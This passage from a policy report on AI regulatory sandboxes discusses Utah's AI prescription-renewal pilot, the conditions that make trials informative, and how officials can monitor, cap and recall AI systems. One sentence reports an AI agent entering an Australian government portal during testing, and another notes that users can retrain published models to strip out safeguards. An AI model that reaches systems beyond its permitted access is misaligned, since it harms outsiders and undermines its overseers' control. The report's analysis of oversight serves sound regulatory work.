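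Postponing the outcome measures also wastes the best chance for a comparison. During phase one, a doctor checks every renewal. If Utah recorded those patients' hospital visits and side effects over the next three months, it could compare them with patients in phase two, whose prescriptions reach the pharmacy before a doctor reviews them. It could also follow similar patients who renewed through an ordinary clinic.

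Such a study would have to be larger than the first two phases under the original agreement. Suppose 1% of patients normally have a serious problem with their medicine within three months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 patients in each group, compared with 1,250 in the first two phases together. The change to 250 prescriptions per group of medicines brings the pilot closer to that size, but researchers would still miss a smaller increase in harm.

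The benefits need measuring too, because they are the main argument for taking the risk. Officials cite estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicine as prescribed, and many of Utah's rural counties are short of doctors. Quick renewals could prevent some of those deaths if they reach people who would otherwise run out of medicine. If most users would have got a refill from a clinic the following week, the AI saves them an appointment but does little for their health. It could even leave them worse off if a doctor would have noticed another problem at that appointment, a risk that Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) raises. Doctronic could ask users how many days of medicine they had left and when they last saw a doctor, and Utah could publish the answers alongside the agreement rates.

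## Which lessons from other sectors apply to AI

Lessons from regulating drugs, driverless cars and financial products apply well to an AI tool with one narrow task, such as renewing prescriptions, but much less to a general-purpose model, which the same person might use to write code and to ask about chest pain. A trial of such a model covers only a fraction of what people will do with it, and if the company publishes the model for download, no regulator can recall it.

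### Six conditions for a useful trial

Officials learn most from a trial when they know what the product is for, can count the harm it does, have something to compare it with, and can rely on the product staying the same. They can run the trial safely if they can limit how many people the product reaches and can withdraw it.

| Condition | Drug | Driverless car | Financial product | AI that renews prescriptions | General-purpose model |
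|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Yes, on the label | Yes, driving in an approved area | Usually | Yes, listed drugs only | No |
| Countable harm | Yes, with a control group | Yes, crashes and injuries | Partly, as some losses take years to appear | Yes, if someone follows the patients | For a few uses |
| Known comparator | Older treatment or placebo | Human drivers on the same streets | Established product of the same kind | Doctors renewing the same drugs | Different for every use |
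| Stable product | Yes | No, the software changes | Partly | Only if the company freezes the version | No |
| Cap on exposure | Before approval, but rarely after | Yes, by fleet size and area | Yes, by number of customers | Yes, by number of patients | Only while the company hosts it |
| Ability to recall | Yes, but it can take years | Yes, within weeks | Yes, and the firm may repay losses | Yes, at once | At once if hosted, never if published |

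None of the established sectors meets all six conditions. Drugs do best on the first four but are the hardest to limit and recall once they are on sale. Driverless cars change with every software update but are much easier to take off the road.

The prescription tool could meet every condition if Utah tracked what happened to patients as well as how often the tool agreed with doctors, and required the company to keep the same version of the software throughout each phase. If the tool runs on another firm's model, the company would also need a contract that stops the supplier from changing the model during the trial.

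### What breaks for general-purpose models

Suppose a trial records 10,000 conversations with a chatbot and no serious harm. By the rule of three, the average rate of harm is probably below 0.03%. But if the conversations are spread evenly over 100 kinds of use, from tax returns to suicidal thoughts, each kind has only 100 conversations, and the upper limit on its rate of harm is 3%. The trial sets no limit for uses nobody tried, and people who want help with fraud are unlikely to volunteer. Each update also weakens the evidence for every use, because a change that improves the tax advice could make the medical advice worse.

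Every copy of a model also has the same faults. If 1,000 clinics each have a doctor with a 1% chance of overlooking a newly discovered drug interaction, about 10 clinics will overlook it. If they all use the same software instead, with the same 1% chance, the average is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that no clinic makes the mistake and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. Clean records from 50 clinics would therefore amount to 50 separate tests of the doctors, but something much closer to a single test of the software. An advantage of shared faults is that a report from one clinic can reveal the problem everywhere, and one correct repair fixes every copy.

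Harm to outsiders is harder to contain with AI than with cars. A robotaxi can hit only people near it, so a city can warn its residents and count the injuries. The victim of a fraudulent email or a break-in by an AI agent could live anywhere. During testing, for example, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal. Officials would have to limit which outside systems the agent could reach, since limiting the number of users would not have helped.

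The last difference is that a company cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can use the weights to run the model. Car makers can trace registered owners for a recall, and drug companies can contact pharmacies, but nobody has a full list of who has downloaded a published model. Users can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. Publication is therefore permanent, even if the exemption that allowed it expires. Regulators should treat publication as the end of the trial and require the full evidence first.

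### Where AI is easier to supervise

As long as a company runs a model on its own computers, officials can have better information than drug regulators get. The company can log every request and answer. It can also test a new version on past requests before releasing it, admit users in stages, and switch the system off for everyone within minutes.

Complete logs are useful only if someone examines them. Reading a million conversations a month at two minutes each would take more than 200 full-time reviewers. A random sample of 3,000 with no serious failures would put the failure rate below about 0.1%, which could still mean up to about 1,000 failures a month. Logs also don't show whether a user later went to hospital.

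Rerunning old cases through the updated system partly makes up for the lack of a stable product. If an update changes the decision on 40 of 10,000 past prescription requests, doctors can check those 40 before the update affects any patient. This works less well for conversations, because a different first answer would have led the user to ask different questions. CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026) reports that artificial test data sometimes proved inadequate in real experiments. The policy note draws on a workshop and written advice from researchers, officials and practitioners.

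The same note recommends measuring how well people oversee a system, including how often reviewers override it and how many of its errors they detect. Officials need both figures, because a low override rate could mean the AI is accurate or the reviewers are not paying attention. Suppose reviewers override 20 of 1,000 decisions, and officials also plant 50 decisions they know to be wrong, which they remove before anyone acts on them. If the reviewers catch 40 of the 50, they probably catch about 80% of real errors too, so the 20 overrides suggest about 25 real errors, five of which got through. The estimate assumes that every override was justified and that the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones.

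Fast withdrawal depends on the law as well as the technology, as the long dispute over withdrawing Makena showed. An AI exemption that gives a company 30 days to fix a breach, as the SANDBOX Act would, gives up one of the main advantages of a hosted system, which is that it can be shut off quickly. Users also need an alternative when the system is shut off, particularly if they rely on it for medicine.

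### Proposals for AI sandboxes

Much of the writing on AI sandboxes recommends that regulators offer advice before granting waivers, because advice leaves every protection in place. Nabil (2025), in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, would allow relief only where a particular rule materially impedes a test, and would use the results to reform the rule for every similar firm. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), following the OECD, includes a check that the sandbox is the least intrusive means available. Allen adds that a sandbox can lead start-ups to expect that the law will yield to innovation, which discourages them from designing compliant products.

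A regulator can also increase relief in steps. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *How can AI regulatory sandboxes realise their potential under the AI Act?* describes a range from tailored guidance to a temporary legal exemption. It proposes reserving sandbox places for new, useful products whose legal position is very uncertain. This would exclude a company that understands a rule but finds it expensive to follow. Contributors to the CybeRights note likewise reject cost or difficulty alone as a reason to relax a rule, because clearer guidance or shared testing facilities may solve the problem.

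Caps on exposure limit the damage from a fault that nobody foresaw. Ahern notes that a scaled-down test also leaves room to modify the product. Nabil proposes a test of one to two years, with a few months' flexibility. For AI, a time limit is not enough, because a popular chatbot can reach millions of people in a week. The cap should count everyone the system's decisions affect, including people who never signed up. An agent should also have a list of systems it may enter.

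Independent review of outcomes matters because both the company and the officials who admitted it to the sandbox want the trial to succeed. The CybeRights note recommends fixing the test protocol and the criteria for success in advance, and having other officials check the assessment for bias. The appliedAI Institute wants a separate unit to run the sandbox because it considers market inspectors too averse to risk for experiments. Inspectors who had not spent a year helping the company could also judge its product more independently. But they should have the final say on safety, or the separation would remove the most cautious people from the decision.

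Publishing sandbox results lets other companies and regulators learn from tests they did not run. CIPL's *Designing Effective Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) recommends exit reports or summaries, with protection for commercial secrets. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can block publication of its exit report. The appliedAI Institute proposes preventing this by making consent to publish the key findings a condition of entry, with a standard template that separates public from confidential sections. The CybeRights note recommends publishing failures too, and treating a sandbox that reports none as a sign that something has gone unreported. That suspicion is reasonable, though a small sandbox could have no failures in a given year.

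As with drugs, relief should expire unless officials publish their reasons for extending it. Otherwise it can easily persist, as it did for the Canadian cryptocurrency platforms. For AI, relief could also lapse when the company makes a major change to the model, since the evidence would then describe an older product.

Finally, companies should stay liable for the harm they cause. Like the FCA, *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) warns that a waiver can make a claim harder to prove even where the right to sue survives, because an injured person may no longer be able to prove negligence by showing that the company broke the waived rule. Ahern suggests compulsory insurance to compensate outsiders for losses caused by a test, an approach Britain took for automated vehicles in 2018. One contributor to the CybeRights note would go further and let outsiders injured by a test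 hold the state liable, which would give officials a financial reason to be careful about which companies they admit.

### Would companies still join?

A sandbox with strict conditions may attract no companies. There is little direct evidence from the EU, where only one country had a working AI sandbox as of May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Ahern expects many companies to hesitate. They would have to show trade secrets to officials who may also deal with their competitors, and might reveal that they are far from complying. They would remain liable for injuries and get little relief from the rules. They also wouldn't get a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a product complies, which they could get by following official technical standards once these exist. Companies with enough money can hire lawyers and private testers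 instead.

American experience suggests that waiving rules doesn't guarantee that firms will join a sandbox. At least ten states created financial sandboxes, but Nabil reports that several had admitted no firms by late 2021. Arizona's was one of the more popular, with 11 firms, but Allen found only one current participant in 2025. The British sandbox had admitted more than 100 firms by late 2021, although it relaxes few rules. Britain is a much larger market than Arizona, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules. Still, a regulator's time and a route to a national licence evidently attract firms.

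Governments can also offer benefits that don't remove protections. Singapore gives participants grants and access to AI systems instead of regulatory relief, according to IAPP's *How different jurisdictions approach AI regulatory sandboxes*. The appliedAI Institute suggests offering good data, computing power and fixed response times. These benefits cost public money. There is little robust research on what participants gain from sandboxes, according to the CybeRights note, so governments could easily pay for incentives that companies don't need.

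Whether an empty sandbox is a safety problem depends on what companies do instead. If they comply with the ordinary rules, the public stays protected, but the regulator loses a chance to learn. If they test on the public with less supervision, people are worse off. A regulator with few applicants should find out which is happening before it weakens any conditions, and should try shorter forms and faster answers first.

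### Who would do the supervising?

All of these proposals require staff who understand both the technology and the field where people will use it. Ahern describes a very steep learning curve for European authorities, which need expertise in software, product safety and fundamental rights. The CybeRights note reports that many national authorities are already short of money and staff, and that many will be running a sandbox for the first time. The appliedAI Institute thinks authorities can't realistically fill the gap through recruitment alone. These are expert judgements, not staff counts, but they match the experience of financial regulators, most of whom underestimated the resources a sandbox would take.

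The EU's central AI Office plans to employ more than 140 experts, but national authorities will run most of the sandboxes. In the United States, Nabil would replace the SANDBOX Act's central program with separate sandboxes under sector regulators, because the White House office lacks their enforcement powers and specialist knowledge.

The appliedAI Institute suggests bringing in outside experts and admitting products in batches from one sector. The same few specialists could then examine a whole batch of hospital tools and compare them with one another. Outside experts could quickly fill gaps in an authority's knowledge, but the people who know a new AI system best often work for its maker or a competitor, so authorities would need strict conflict-of-interest rules.

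Even with outside help, an authority can read only a limited number of logs and follow a limited number of patients. It should admit only as many trials as it can supervise properly, and make the other applicants wait or use the advice service.
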